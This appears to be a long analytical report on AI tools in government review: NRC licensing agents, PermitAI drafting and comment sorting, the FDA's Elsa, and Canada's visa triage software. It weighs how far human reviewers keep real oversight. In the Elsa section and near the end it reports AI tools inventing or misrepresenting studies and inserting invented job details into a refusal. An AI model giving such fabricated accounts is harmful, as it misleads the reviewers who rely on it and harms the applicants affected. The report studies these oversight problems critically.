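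Under the proposal, the applicant and the regulator would each run agents with access to their own private documents. The agents would exchange messages through a shared system that keeps a permanent signed record. Authorised staff could read the record and intervene at any time. A named person would have to sign any binding act, such as a formal request for information or the release of a safety evaluation.

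To see what the exchanges consist of, Dave and colleagues collected 1,236 documents from the NRC's files on advanced reactors, including designs by NuScale, Holtec, X-energy and Kairos. A language model labelled each document by subject, type of action and any "blocking issue". They report no human check of those labels. Responses to requests for information made up 69% of the documents, and 95% of all documents had no blocking issue.

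A blocking issue here means that work had to wait for something outside the exchange, such as guidance from the NRC or data from a vendor. The 95% of documents without one may still include serious safety questions that take engineers weeks to answer. In the paper's cost model, 12% of requests are routine, 24% are standard, 57% are complex, meaning that they need deep engineering analysis across several branches, and 7% are novel. The routine and standard requests, about a third of the total, look like simple candidates for automation.

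Dave and colleagues then estimate the cost and duration of a review with 4,000 requests for information.

| Arrangement | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional review, reconstructed | $89 million | 42 months |
| Agents inside each organisation only | $54–73 million | 21 months |
| Agents that also exchange messages | $21–44 million | 15 months |

The projected savings are 50% to 77% in labour costs and 65% in time. Dave and colleagues calculated the labour figures by multiplying the hours for each kind of request by the share of work they expect agents to take over. In their middle scenario, that share is 72% for complex requests and 55% for novel ones. They base these shares on studies of AI and productivity in consulting, programming and other office work. The equations have no term for a wrong answer that both agents accept, or for the cost of correcting it later.

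People would still do a great deal of the work. The middle scenario reduces their hours from roughly 353,000 to about 107,000. Each novel request would still take 108 hours of human labour.

*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a presentation of the same project, compares the middle estimate of $28 million and 15 months with $500 million and seven years for NuScale. That makes the saving look like 94% instead of 68%, because the $500 million is what NuScale spent to complete its whole design application, while the $28 million covers only resolving the requests.

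The working demonstration was much smaller than the model. It was a mock review of fault-detection software for a sodium purification system at an Argonne test facility, and the same project supplied the agents for both sides. In one exchange, which took less than two minutes, the regulator's agent requested the software's detection settings and then asked how the software had performed against realistic faults. The applicant's agent provided the settings, detection times and results from 10,000 simulated runs.

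In the other exchange, the regulator's agent asked how the developers had verified the software. Two rounds of answers showed that the formal test reports were incomplete and that nobody had independently reviewed the results. The agent drafted a formal request for the missing evidence, and the process stopped for a human reviewer to approve it. The demonstration did not include the engineering work needed to answer the request.

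In the second exchange, the automation was useful because it gave a person a specific problem and a record of how it arose. The first is more worrying for oversight because the agent closed the question itself, so no reviewer had to decide whether faults in a simulation resembled those in a real sodium system. The exchange is in the log, but a reviewer would have to look for it. The same is true of unflagged files, and this proposal could produce thousands of closed exchanges.

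### What happens to the other 5%

The blocked cases stay with people, who have to obtain the missing guidance or data. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that no protocol can remove these dependencies. The blocked cases are few but have a large effect on the schedule, because they are concentrated among the hardest questions. The model's assumed blocking rates are zero for routine requests, 7% for complex ones and 13% for novel ones.

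The 15-month duration depends on the 291 novel requests, which take longest. In the model, pre-application work takes a fixed six months, and the novel requests take the next 266 days. The 252 that can proceed in parallel take 104 days, mostly because specialists can review only three a day. The 39 blocked requests then take 162 days, in six successive rounds of 27 days. The blocked requests, about 1% of the total, therefore account for more than half of the 266 days.

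Those 27 days consist of 15 for computation, seven for human review and five for routing. They include no separate allowance for waiting, even though a blocked request is one that is waiting. Dave and colleagues compare their projected 15 months with the 18 months the government now allows for reviews of new reactors. An average wait of just over two weeks in each round would use up the three-month difference. The projection therefore depends heavily on how quickly vendors and NRC managers respond, which the agents do not control.

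### The 18-month deadline

The 18-month limit on NRC licensing reviews of new reactors comes from Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. The separate targets of six to twelve months for uprates are a year older. The order has still affected uprates, since NEI describes the draft guidance on bins as a response to both the order and the number of applications on the way. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed rewriting many of its licensing rules at once, in a 553-page document. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, suggests this may be the most consequential change of its kind in a generation.

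Applicants can use AI to save time as well. In one case, software generated a 208-page reactor licence draft in a day. A specialist who spent three minutes on each page would need more than ten hours to read it, without checking any calculations. Applications this quick to draft may well grow longer just as reviewers get less time to review them. The regulator's model may also miss the same subjects as the applicant's.

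The NRC believes AI is already shortening its licensing reviews, according to its chief data officer, Basia Sall, in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). This is plausible because searching decades of licensing documents takes time and a language model does it quickly. But Dave and colleagues cite NRC figures showing that process improvements without AI cut staff hours by 35% and schedules by 40% for licensing actions at operating reactors. Graded review, new templates and dedicated review teams arrived at about the same time as SimplifAI, so showing how many months were due to AI would require comparing similar applications reviewed with and without the tool.

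Shorter reviews could also be less thorough. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which advocates faster licensing, says in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) that the NRC has reduced review times "without changing the diligence or substance of its evaluations". That may be true of the improvements so far. But graded review deliberately changes how much diligence each area receives, so its defenders need to show that the staff have reduced it in the right places.

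The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* states that AI is not "used as a substitute for professional judgment or legal interpretation". This rules out letting a model grant licences, but it leaves open how much independent judgment a reviewer uses when accepting a table of 120 proposed bins near the end of a long day.

Critics of the faster reviews have focused on the pressure surrounding that judgment. At a budget hearing, senators questioned how the agency was guarding against risk while speeding up licensing. FedScoop found high staff turnover and growing workloads at the time. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* describes officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, sitting on the board that oversees the NRC's reforms. A White House spokesperson replied that regulation had stifled nuclear energy for decades and that experienced NRC experts were carrying out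 the changes.

That reply has some merit, since slow reviews have drawbacks and an uprate adds power without a new plant, but it would be more reassuring if the agency were keeping its experts. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in June 2026 that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations outstanding since May 2025. Among the areas it highlights is having enough knowledgeable staff to review licences (GAO, 2026). The NRC hopes that SimplifAI will preserve what departing employees know. The tool can retrieve their old evaluations, but someone who understands the cooling system still has to notice when it belongs in bin 3.

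## Model-written drafts in environmental and drug reviews

The NRC's SimplifAI proposes how closely specialists should read an application. Two other US government systems write text that specialists must check. PermitAI condenses public comments and drafts parts of environmental reviews, while Elsa, the FDA's internal assistant, summarises and compares documents for the agency's staff. PermitAI's errors are much easier to assess than Elsa's because its developers have published comparisons of its output with experts' work.

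### What PermitAI does

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a mine on public land. The fullest kind of study, an environmental impact statement, describes the project and its alternatives, the current condition of the site and the likely effects. Agency staff or their contractors have usually written these statements, but more applicants will probably write their own, leaving the agency to review them.

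Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre, is building a set of tools called PermitAI for environmental reviews. According to the laboratory's *PermitAI*, the tools sort public comments, check citations against current regulations, suggest exemptions that might apply to a project, and help experts draft documents with citations to the sources. The laboratory presents the tools as support for expert review, not a replacement for it.

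The exemptions, called categorical exclusions, cover types of project that normally have little environmental effect and so need no detailed study. A wrong suggestion resembles a wrong bin at the NRC, because a wrongly exempted project does not get the study that might have revealed the mistake. The laboratory's page gives no error rate for this tool, though the laboratory has published tests of comment sorting and drafting.

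### How much of the public's comments gets through

A large proposal can attract thousands of letters. Experts mark the substantive passages and sort them into categories such as "cultural resources", and the agency then responds. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *CommentNEPA* (2025) estimates that the work takes about five minutes per comment.

CommentNEPA, the PermitAI tool for this job, summarises each letter, extracts its concerns with supporting quotations, assigns the concerns to categories and summarises each category. The software uses text matching to confirm that every quotation appears in the letter, which should prevent invented ones. It also stores every prompt and output, so an expert can trace a summary back to its source letters.

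*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) compared the tool's output with what experts had done on four past proposals. The tool ran without expert feedback.

| Proposal | Letters | Quoted sentences that experts had also marked | Expert-marked sentences that the tool quoted | Experts' categories that the tool also chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
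| Nuclear fuel factory licence | 49 | 90.7% | 47.0% | 57.1% |
| Comanche Peak nuclear plant licence | 82 | 58.0% | 30.1% | 42.0% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 80.8% | 17.9% | 48.9% |
| Western solar plan | 1,198 | 72.7% | 23.5% | 50.7% |
| All | 1,616 | 73.7% | 23.1% | 49.9% |

The tool's quotes were usually relevant, but its coverage was low. The 23% probably overstates the loss, because an expert may mark a whole paragraph where the tool needs only one sentence to capture the same concern. The last column, which is closer to what matters, shows that when an expert found a category of concern in a letter, the tool found the same category only half the time. Some of those misses may be near misses, since the solar plan had 62 categories and many of them could overlap. Raab and colleagues caution that the two methods are not directly comparable.

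They also found that the tool quoted a smaller share of the marked sentences in longer letters, but did not determine whether it loses critical information. This is worrying because the long letters probably include many of the technical ones, from scientists, lawyers and other agencies.

In a later slide presentation, also titled *PermitAI*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory claims average time savings of 94% and says the tool sorted comments "generally similarly" to experts. The laboratory doesn't explain in the slides how it measured either result. If the 94% applied to the full five minutes, an expert would have 18 seconds left for each comment, enough to read a short summary but not a ten-page letter. For 10,000 comments, the work would fall from 833 hours to 50. An agency could then spend 100 hours reading the 300 longest letters in full, at 20 minutes each, and still save over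 80% of the original time.

Sheridan (2026), in *Where AI Fits, and Where It Doesn't*, counts comment sorting among the reliable uses of AI because the reviewer "still reads, still decides, still signs". Results from Raab and colleagues suggest that this is true only if the reviewer reads some of the letters, not just the summaries.

Choosing a more accurate model may not solve the problem. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four language models 1,260 public comments on a federal rule about what shops must stock if they accept food assistance benefits. All four were 93% to 96% accurate, on average, at telling whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, but they organised the arguments very differently. One model produced 137 distinct themes on average and another produced 237. An official who read only one model's summary would not know that another had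 organised the same comments differently.

Najera and colleagues propose sending people the comments on which models disagree. This is sensible triage, but it cannot find an argument that all the models miss. In a smaller test with 40 comments, a human annotator labelled them independently and then saw the models' labels. When the annotator changed a label, the new one was often an idea that none of the models had suggested. This is a good reason for people to also read some of the comments on which the models agree.

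### How well the models draft

*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can write sections of an environmental impact statement. Its 102 tasks are based on published statements from 19 agencies. The original sections averaged 1,266 words and six references. The project involved 19 experts in fields such as biology, geology, engineering and law, all with experience drafting these statements.

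For each task, an expert wrote instructions for the agent and a separate marking guide. One task was to describe land use and views at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its instructions listed the source documents, asked for five paragraphs and specified what some paragraphs should cover, including what the public can see of the site at night. Its marking guide listed the facts a good draft would contain. Across all the tasks, the experts wrote more than 350 criteria, which the researchers grouped under accuracy, clarity, structure and references. Scores ran from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partially correct with some omissions and 4 meant mostly correct with minor omissions.

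The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, three coding agents that can open files, search the web and revise their own work. Each agent wrote five drafts per task, and three language models graded every draft five times. The researchers also tested the underlying models in a simpler setup that retrieved relevant passages and wrote drafts from them. Those drafts scored only 2.2 to 2.4 overall.

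The experts could not grade every draft, so the researchers sampled 25 tasks and gave the experts the draft from each agent that the model graders had chosen as best. Each expert graded anonymous drafts for the task they had written. Outside experts also graded 33 drafts, and their scores did not suggest that the original experts had been too generous.

| Agent | Model graders, accuracy | Model graders, clarity | Model graders, overall | Experts, overall |
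|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 3.43 |

The experts and every model grader, including those from OpenAI and Google, ranked Claude Code first, so graders favoring their own company's model can't explain its lead. The model graders ranked Codex second and Gemini third, but the experts reversed that order. The average gap between a model's grade and an expert's was 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the agent and the grader. Acharya and colleagues describe the agreement on ranking as moderate to strong, which seems generous given that there were only three agents and the model graders agreed with the experts only on first place. Model grades may be good enough for rough comparisons between systems, but they are too imprecise for an agency to use in deciding which drafts an expert can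 skip.

The model graders scored every agent more than a point lower for accuracy than for clarity. If those scores are right, a draft's polish is a poor guide to its accuracy. The experts saw a much smaller gap, and none for Claude Code, but they did find recurring problems. Gemini's drafts put data in the wrong place, were vague about geography and relied on generic language. Some of Codex's drafts needed more work than writing the section without AI would have taken. Claude Code's drafts were often too long and occasionally had data errors, but in several cases the experts judged them as good as the published text or better.

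These agents ran on models from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The test's design is a more lasting limitation, because the experts had already chosen the sources and listed what each section needed to cover. Those are two of the main things an expert does when drafting a real statement.

Real sources can also contradict each other. OpenAI (2026), which worked with the laboratory on the benchmark, acknowledges that models may not flag incomplete, inconsistent or outdated sources unless told to. The benchmark does not score this separately. If one report puts the groundwater at four metres and another at nine, a draft may give one figure with a correct citation, and the reader will not know that the sources conflict.

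### How much time the drafts save

OpenAI reports that the 19 experts said agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. This saving is potential, not measured, and the announcement doesn't explain how the experts arrived at it. Acharya and colleagues did measure how long the agents took, which averaged about 8 to 14 minutes per draft.

If five hours is 15% of the work, a subsection takes about 33 hours without AI and 28 with it. That seems a modest saving for a draft that takes ten minutes, but it is fairly reassuring for oversight, because 28 hours leaves time for someone to read the sources. A claimed saving of 90% would be much harder to reconcile with careful checking.

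### Why a draft is harder to check than a flag

A flag gives the reviewer one point to check. With a draft, the reviewer can check each sentence against its citation, but to find an omission, they have to know what the draft should have included.

Suppose a model drafts a section on wetlands from six reports totalling 300 pages (all numbers here are invented). Page 212 mentions a seasonal pool where a protected salamander breeds, and the draft leaves it out. Every sentence in the draft is true and correctly cited. An expert could read the draft in six minutes and check its citations in an hour without learning about the pool. Reading the reports themselves would take ten hours at two minutes a page. Citations make it much quicker to check the draft's claims, but they don't help the expert find omissions, because a missing fact has no citation to follow.

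An expert who had written the section would have had to read the reports and might have found the pool. An expert who knows the area might also ask why the draft doesn't mention amphibians. But a well-organised draft makes them less likely to think of that question, because it gives them an idea of which subjects matter before they have thought about it themselves.

In DraftNEPABench, experts could notice omissions because they had written down what a good section should contain before they saw any drafts. An agency could ask its reviewers to do the same. A specialist might spend half an hour listing the species, sources and effects they expect to find, then open the draft and look for each one. This wouldn't reveal anything the specialist had never thought of, but it would keep the draft from determining what they look for.

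### Citations that do not exist

Agencies also have to check drafts that other people's models have written. In the conference talk *Beyond the hype*, environmental consultant Schramm (2026) warned that agencies are already receiving AI-generated documents with fabricated citations, references to the wrong regulations and generic text that is not about the site. Schramm gave no counts and named no cases, so the problem's frequency is unknown. Sheridan, who attended the talk, repeats the account but adds no independent evidence.

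Fabricated citations are serious, but they are among the easier errors to catch. A reviewer can look up six references in perhaps half an hour, and software can do much of that work. It takes longer to find out that a real study doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Schramm's example of empty text is harder still for software to catch, because it contains no false citation. In place of an analysis, the paragraph repeatedly calls wetlands important and then promises that mitigation will reduce the impacts, without saying what the mitigation is.

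Schramm also pointed out that newer models can search a whole set of documents for contradictions and unsupported conclusions. Agencies could use these models before publication, and opponents could use them to prepare a lawsuit. This gives agencies a strong reason to check their drafts, provided they have the time.

### Deadlines and the time left for checking

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The permitting law began as a bipartisan Senate bill. Labour unions and the clean energy industry supported it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026). It speeds up approvals but also weakens several major environmental and historic preservation laws, Treisman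 (2026) reported in *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) analysed the bill shortly before the House passed it. The bill sets deadlines for nearly every stage of an environmental review. An agency that misses one may have to reassign staff time, and if the delay lasts long enough, the head of a "key" permitting agency cannot travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. Events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and government shutdowns of more than two weeks can excuse a delay, but staff shortages and small budgets cannot. The agency must prove that an exception applies by clear and convincing evidence.

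The Federation of American Scientists also wants Congress to pay for rebuilding agencies' capacity. Without more staff, the deadlines could easily use up whatever time the drafting tools save. Suppose a team of ten has just enough time to spend 33 hours on each subsection, and then three people leave. The other seven have 23 hours for each. With AI drafts they need 28, so they have to cut five hours of work. They can't cut the drafting, because the statement needs text and the agent has already produced it in ten minutes. The easiest work to cut is reading the source reports, since nobody outside the team can tell from the finished section whether they read them.

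The penalties for lateness increase this pressure because an agency can avoid them by publishing an incomplete analysis on time, although it may later lose in court. Supporters of deadlines can fairly reply that reviews also drag on for reasons unrelated to careful reading, such as slow coordination between agencies. The bill tries to settle more quickly which agency leads a review, which would save time without reducing scrutiny. But a deadline alone also lets an agency save time by reading less.

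### Elsa at the FDA

In June 2025, the FDA gave all its staff access to Elsa, a language model that helps with reading, writing and summarising. In its launch announcement, the agency said Elsa's uses included summarising adverse events (harmful reactions in patients), comparing drug labels and writing code for databases. Staff were also using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans.

The agency has promoted Elsa by claiming that it did in six minutes what would have taken a reviewer two to three days. Taken literally, with eight-hour days, that is 160 to 240 times as fast. But the six minutes covers only producing the text, not checking it, and the claim doesn't cover how much the model got wrong or left out. If the reviewer then spent a full day comparing the text with the source documents, Elsa would still have saved an impressive one or two days. If the reviewer accepted it after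 a quick read, part of the time saved would come from skipping the review.

In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa, the agency's AI tool, invent studies and misrepresent real ones. One employee said that anything staff did not have time to double-check was unreliable. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could "hallucinate", or present invented material as fact. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said that he had not heard those particular concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool.

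Because use is voluntary, a reviewer who distrusts Elsa can avoid it, but the greater risk comes from a reviewer who trusts it too much. The employees' accounts don't show how often Elsa's answers included invented studies, and neither the launch announcement nor the six-minute claim came with an error rate. An invented study in one answer out of ten would make the tool nearly useless for research, while one in ten thousand might be tolerable if reviewers looked up every reference.

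Elsa's early versions also lacked access to many of the companies' submissions, according to the employees who spoke to CNN. That limited its value for reviewing drugs. The 2026 versions can draw on the submissions, and reviewers can look up the relevant passages, which should make invented studies less of a problem. Omissions become more important, however. A reviewer would not have mistaken a general chatbot's answer for the contents of an application, but could easily read a summary of the application instead of the application itself.

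As the NRC could with its bins, the FDA could measure this on past applications. The FDA could count how many of the problems its reviewers recorded are missing from Elsa's summaries, then give some of those summaries to reviewers who had not worked on the drugs and see how many of the omissions they notice.

### Do drafts free experts for judgment?

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) makes the agencies' case for these tools, arguing that drafting agents can free experts for "more complex analysis and careful review". Acharya adds that the systems still need human oversight. The argument has considerable merit. Formatting references and copying acreages from old reports are poor uses of a biologist's time, and experts with no reason to inflate their scores gave the best agent's drafts an average of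 4.10 out of 5.

The evidence for the rest of the claim is much weaker. DraftNEPABench graded the agents' unedited drafts, so it shows how much a reviewer would need to correct but not how much a reviewer would correct. It also did not track how experts would use any time saved. A fair test would give some experts a model's draft and have others write the same section unaided, then ask a third group to look for errors and omissions in the finished versions. If the assisted sections were at least as complete, the agencies' argument would be much stronger.

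Some developers want to do much more than save a few hours. Sheridan describes a workshop at which James McWalter, chief executive of the software company Paces, demonstrated a tool that cut two to twelve weeks of drafting to less than twenty minutes. McWalter's goal was full automation. An audience member objected that permits could become "just checkboxes".

Even partial automation may gradually weaken reviewers' judgment. Sheridan argues that reviewers develop this judgment through years of analytical work that AI is now taking over, and that no one has yet found another way to teach it. Today's experts can notice that a draft doesn't mention amphibians because they have written many such sections. Their successors may have only read them, and if the model-written sections regularly left something out, a new reviewer could come to see the omission as normal. An agency could guard against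 this by having junior staff write some sections from scratch each year and then compare them with a model's version, though the new deadlines would make it hard to set aside the time.

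## Canada's triage of visa applications

PermitAI and Elsa are too new to have much of a public record, but Canada's immigration department has used software to sort visitor-visa applications since 2018 and has published assessments of it. The software sorts files with if-then rules about facts such as whether Canada has approved the traveller before. It is not a language model and writes no text. It is still a useful example because it has run for years at national scale, and because an officer who opens a sorted file faces much the same difficulty whatever sorted it.

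Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began by sorting online applications from China and then India. It had put more than a million applications through the system by January 2022, when it extended the sorting to all visitor-visa applications from abroad (IRCC, 2022).

### How the system sorts an application

A visitor has to meet two sets of requirements. Eligibility concerns the visit itself, including whether the applicant has enough money and will leave on time. Admissibility includes security and criminal checks. The software rules only on eligibility, and only in the applicant's favour. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration's *Promoting Fairness in Canadian Immigration Decisions* describes the sequence:

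1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex files, such as those of applicants with a past conviction or children travelling alone. These go straight to an officer for a full review.
2. Rules that machine learning has derived from thousands of past officer decisions sort the remaining files into three tiers of complexity.
3. The software approves eligibility for the simplest tier. Officers assess eligibility in the other two tiers in the usual way.
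4. An officer checks the admissibility of the files the software has approved and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the software's finding on eligibility.

A typical routine applicant has had a Canadian visa in the past ten years. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, lawyers, policy staff, officers and data analysts review the machine-learned rules before use, and the system cannot adopt new rules by itself. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, since an applicant who knew them would know which facts to invent.

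### What the approve-only rule protects

Approve-only automation is the system's main safeguard. The software never recommends a refusal, so a person reviews every application that is refused and takes responsibility for the decision. US Medicare similarly requires a clinician to review an insurer's denial. Canada goes further for visitor visas, where an officer also makes the final decision on approvals. However, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the electronic travel authorisation, a lighter permission for visitors who don't need a visa, among the programmes in which software can grant final approval.

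The department told the news outlet New Canadian Media that its tools do not make or alter decisions (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*). That is hard to reconcile with its own explanation that the tools approve "all or part of the application", because finding someone eligible is a decision even if another one follows.

IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system lets IRCC assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster. A ten-minute assessment would now take 1.3 minutes if that means 87% less time, or 5.3 minutes if it means 87% more files an hour. The figure excludes the admissibility check and files the software does not approve, so the share of time saved across the whole caseload must be smaller.

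### What the official assessments examined

Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that rates an automated system from level I to level IV. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of the visitor visa system. It has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which require a long answer. The system was rated level II, or moderate. The immigration department (IRCC) rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software can only approve applications. That rating therefore depends on the approve-only rule working as intended, and the questionnaire doesn't test whether it does.

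Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model and praised the choice of a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. It also endorsed retraining the model every three months and looked at how the developers handled the scarcity of refusals. If officers approve most applicants, a model that approves everybody will be right most of the time, so the developers removed some of the data to make refusals count for more. The reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

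This was a competent review of a statistical model, but it did not examine how officers decide once the model has sorted their files. The council carried it out in 2018, before the model for countries other than China and India existed. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the review does not cover everything in the federal directive on automated decisions, which took effect a year later.

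### How a wrong approval might come to light

IRCC checks the software's approvals. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration described the procedure in May 2022, drawing on an internal document. Every day, officers fully review a random 10% of the files in the simplest tier, and the department expects them to agree with at least 99% of the approvals. Officials also monitor trends in how many files land in each tier to judge whether the model needs retraining.

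Few of the offices described so far have a check this good. Suppose the software approves 1,000 files a day. Officers recheck 100 of them, and the system still meets its target if they disagree with one. At that rate, officers would question about ten of the day's approvals if they reviewed them all, and the sample catches one. The other nine depend on the officer who does the admissibility check, and that officer has no particular reason to reopen a question the software has settled.

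The 99% figure also measures agreement with an officer, so its value depends on how independently the officer judged the file. An officer who knows that a file comes from the simplest tier expects to approve it and may read it less critically.

A visa office has another source of evidence that a building department lacks, because some wrongly approved visitors overstay. *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, a brief to Parliament by the immigration lawyer Bellissimo (2022), notes that IRCC uses data on "non-compliant" visitors when it retrains the model. An overstay shows that an approval was probably a mistake, but this evidence can't identify wrongful refusals, because refused applicants have no chance to show that they would have left on time.

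### Whether a refusal stays independent

According to the impact assessment, officers who review the files that the software has not approved do not know the sorting rules and receive no information about the system's analysis. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, says officers are taught in training that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse the application.

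Hiding the rules stops an officer from copying the software's reasoning, but an officer asked to assess eligibility can still work out that the software has not approved it. The immigration lawyer Steven Meurrens similarly suggests in Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* that an officer who knows a file's tier "might be implicitly swayed".

Data scientists at the foreign ministry raised the same concern about a related system for work permits under a youth exchange programme. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* reports that they had no significant concerns about deploying the tool but warned that officers might be less strict with files it had approved. IRCC replied that it leaves the rules out of the user manual and sends a random sample for full manual assessment twice a week. It believes these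 steps will also keep officers from refusing more of the remaining applicants. The sample is a sensible response to the concern about lenient approvals, but it is less clear how it would reveal excessive refusals among files the tool had not approved.

The refusal rate alone won't reveal them either. In an invented example, officers would refuse 200 of 1,000 applications, and the software approves the eligibility of 400 applicants whom officers would have approved anyway. The other 600 files contain all 200 refusals, so an officer who used to refuse one applicant in five now refuses one in three without having become any stricter.

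That shift may also make officers more suspicious of each file they open, if they learn from experience that a third of their files end in refusal. They may also count the same fact twice. For example, the software may not have treated a file as routine because the applicant has never travelled abroad. An officer who then holds both the lack of travel and the lack of automatic approval against the applicant is treating one weak piece of evidence as two.

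IRCC could test for this by putting the routine files it already samples into the ordinary queue, unmarked as approved by the software. If officers there refused 5% of them, instead of the 1% the target allows, either the software would be approving too many applications or officers would be judging files in that queue more harshly. Officers who knew nothing about the sorting could then reread the refused files to determine which.

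Officers' limited time is another reason to doubt that they judge applications independently of the triage. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each visitor-type application. If that average includes automatically approved files, complex ones may get rather more. But two minutes is hardly enough time to open an applicant's bank statements, let alone form an independent view.

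Another IRCC system, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, was launched in 2023 and uses machine learning to find patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud. The department then picks out new applications for extra verification. Deciding officers do not see the tool's output directly, and IRCC says a two-step process involving people guards against refusals based only on a flag. This protects individual applicants, but staff find more false documents where they look harder, so the tool can influence who is refused even though it never recommends refusal.

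### Who waits

Applicants left out of the fast stream mainly lose time. IRCC says that officers go on to approve most of the files that a similar tool, for visitors extending their stay, doesn't approve. Most of those applicants are only delayed, but the approve-only rule doesn't protect them from delay.

How much applicants with complicated cases lose depends on how the department uses the hours it saves. If an officer needs ten minutes to assess eligibility, automating 400 of 1,000 files frees about 67 hours. Using that time on the other 600 would allow nearly 17 minutes for each, and complicated cases would get more careful attention. If the department uses the time to process more applications instead, these applicants gain nothing. IRCC gives both purposes for the system, and concedes in its briefing note that complexity "will always be a key factor" in how long an application takes.

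Das and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, studied the wait from the applicants' side. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, used software to group them by subject, and closely read the three groups about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. One writer's friend had been refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover because of insufficient funds, and the writer asked whether C$1,500 was not enough. Others compared waiting times or asked whether holding a US visa would speed things up. One pregnant woman was applying again for her parents to visit after a refusal, because she wanted them there for the birth.

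The researchers describe three mismatches between the department's official account and applicants' experiences. Applicants have to guess the criteria, although the department can explain its decision tree to auditors. Applicants also believe that nationality and place of application affect their treatment, while the department's documents describe a uniform procedure. Finally, the department classes the effects as moderate and reversible, but a late decision can mean missing a wedding or losing a job offer.

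These posts cannot show that triage caused any particular delay or refusal. People with bad experiences are probably more likely to post, and none of them could know which tier they were in. The study is more persuasive about what the impact assessment leaves out, such as the fact that a visa that arrives after the baby is born reverses the refusal but not its effects.

Some groups may wait longer than others because the rules were learned from officers' past decisions. Gideon Christian, a witness before the parliamentary committee, warned that an algorithm trained on biased decisions "regurgitates those biases". If officers were once too quick to refuse people from a particular country, the rules will seldom classify applications from such people as routine. The daily sample would not reveal this, because it contains only files that the software approved. IRCC says that its staff vet the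 rules for discriminatory effects and that officers assess everyone fairly "regardless of country of origin". However, Das and colleagues found that the impact assessment covers bias testing for gender but contains little about nationality. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has examined whether the triage produces uneven outcomes.

### The screen an officer reads before refusing

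The approve-only rule determines who may refuse an application, but not what that person reads first. Since 2018, some visa offices have used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from many applications on one screen. It can show "risk indicators" and word flags that officers have proposed and administrators have approved, and it offers a list of possible reasons when an officer refuses an application. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as a tool that simplifies the display of a client's information and does not use AI.

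The committee found that officers using the Chinook spreadsheet in 2021 refused 42% of visitor-visa applications, compared with an average of 26%. Since officers used Chinook for a fifth of all applications, the refusal rate for the rest must have been about 22%. Chinook may not have caused the gap, because offices used it only for applications from overseas, while the average included people already in Canada. The committee called for more investigation. It found no sign that IRCC had checked Chinook's effect on decisions, although the department used a daily sample to check the triage software that approves applicants. IRCC's list of tools now shows an impact assessment of Chinook as in progress.

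Generative AI could widen this gap. IRCC forbids officers to use it to support decisions on applications. Its briefing note also mentions generative AI for creating summaries and an internal chatbot, launched in early 2026, that helps staff with writing and analysis. According to New Canadian Media, the *Toronto Star* reported in March that IRCC had refused a permanent-residence applicant after a review assisted by generative AI included invented details of her job duties. A person may well have signed that refusal, as the rule requires.

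### Federal Court rulings on officers' tools

Refused applicants receive written reasons, and IRCC says they can ask it to reconsider. They can also go to the Federal Court, whose cases on decision-making tools have so far mostly concerned Chinook. *Ocran* (2022), a challenge to a study-permit refusal, raised the question of whether the official record was deficient without the Chinook spreadsheets, which the department had not kept. The court dismissed the case on other grounds and left that question open, according to *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, a survey by the immigration lawyers' association CILA.

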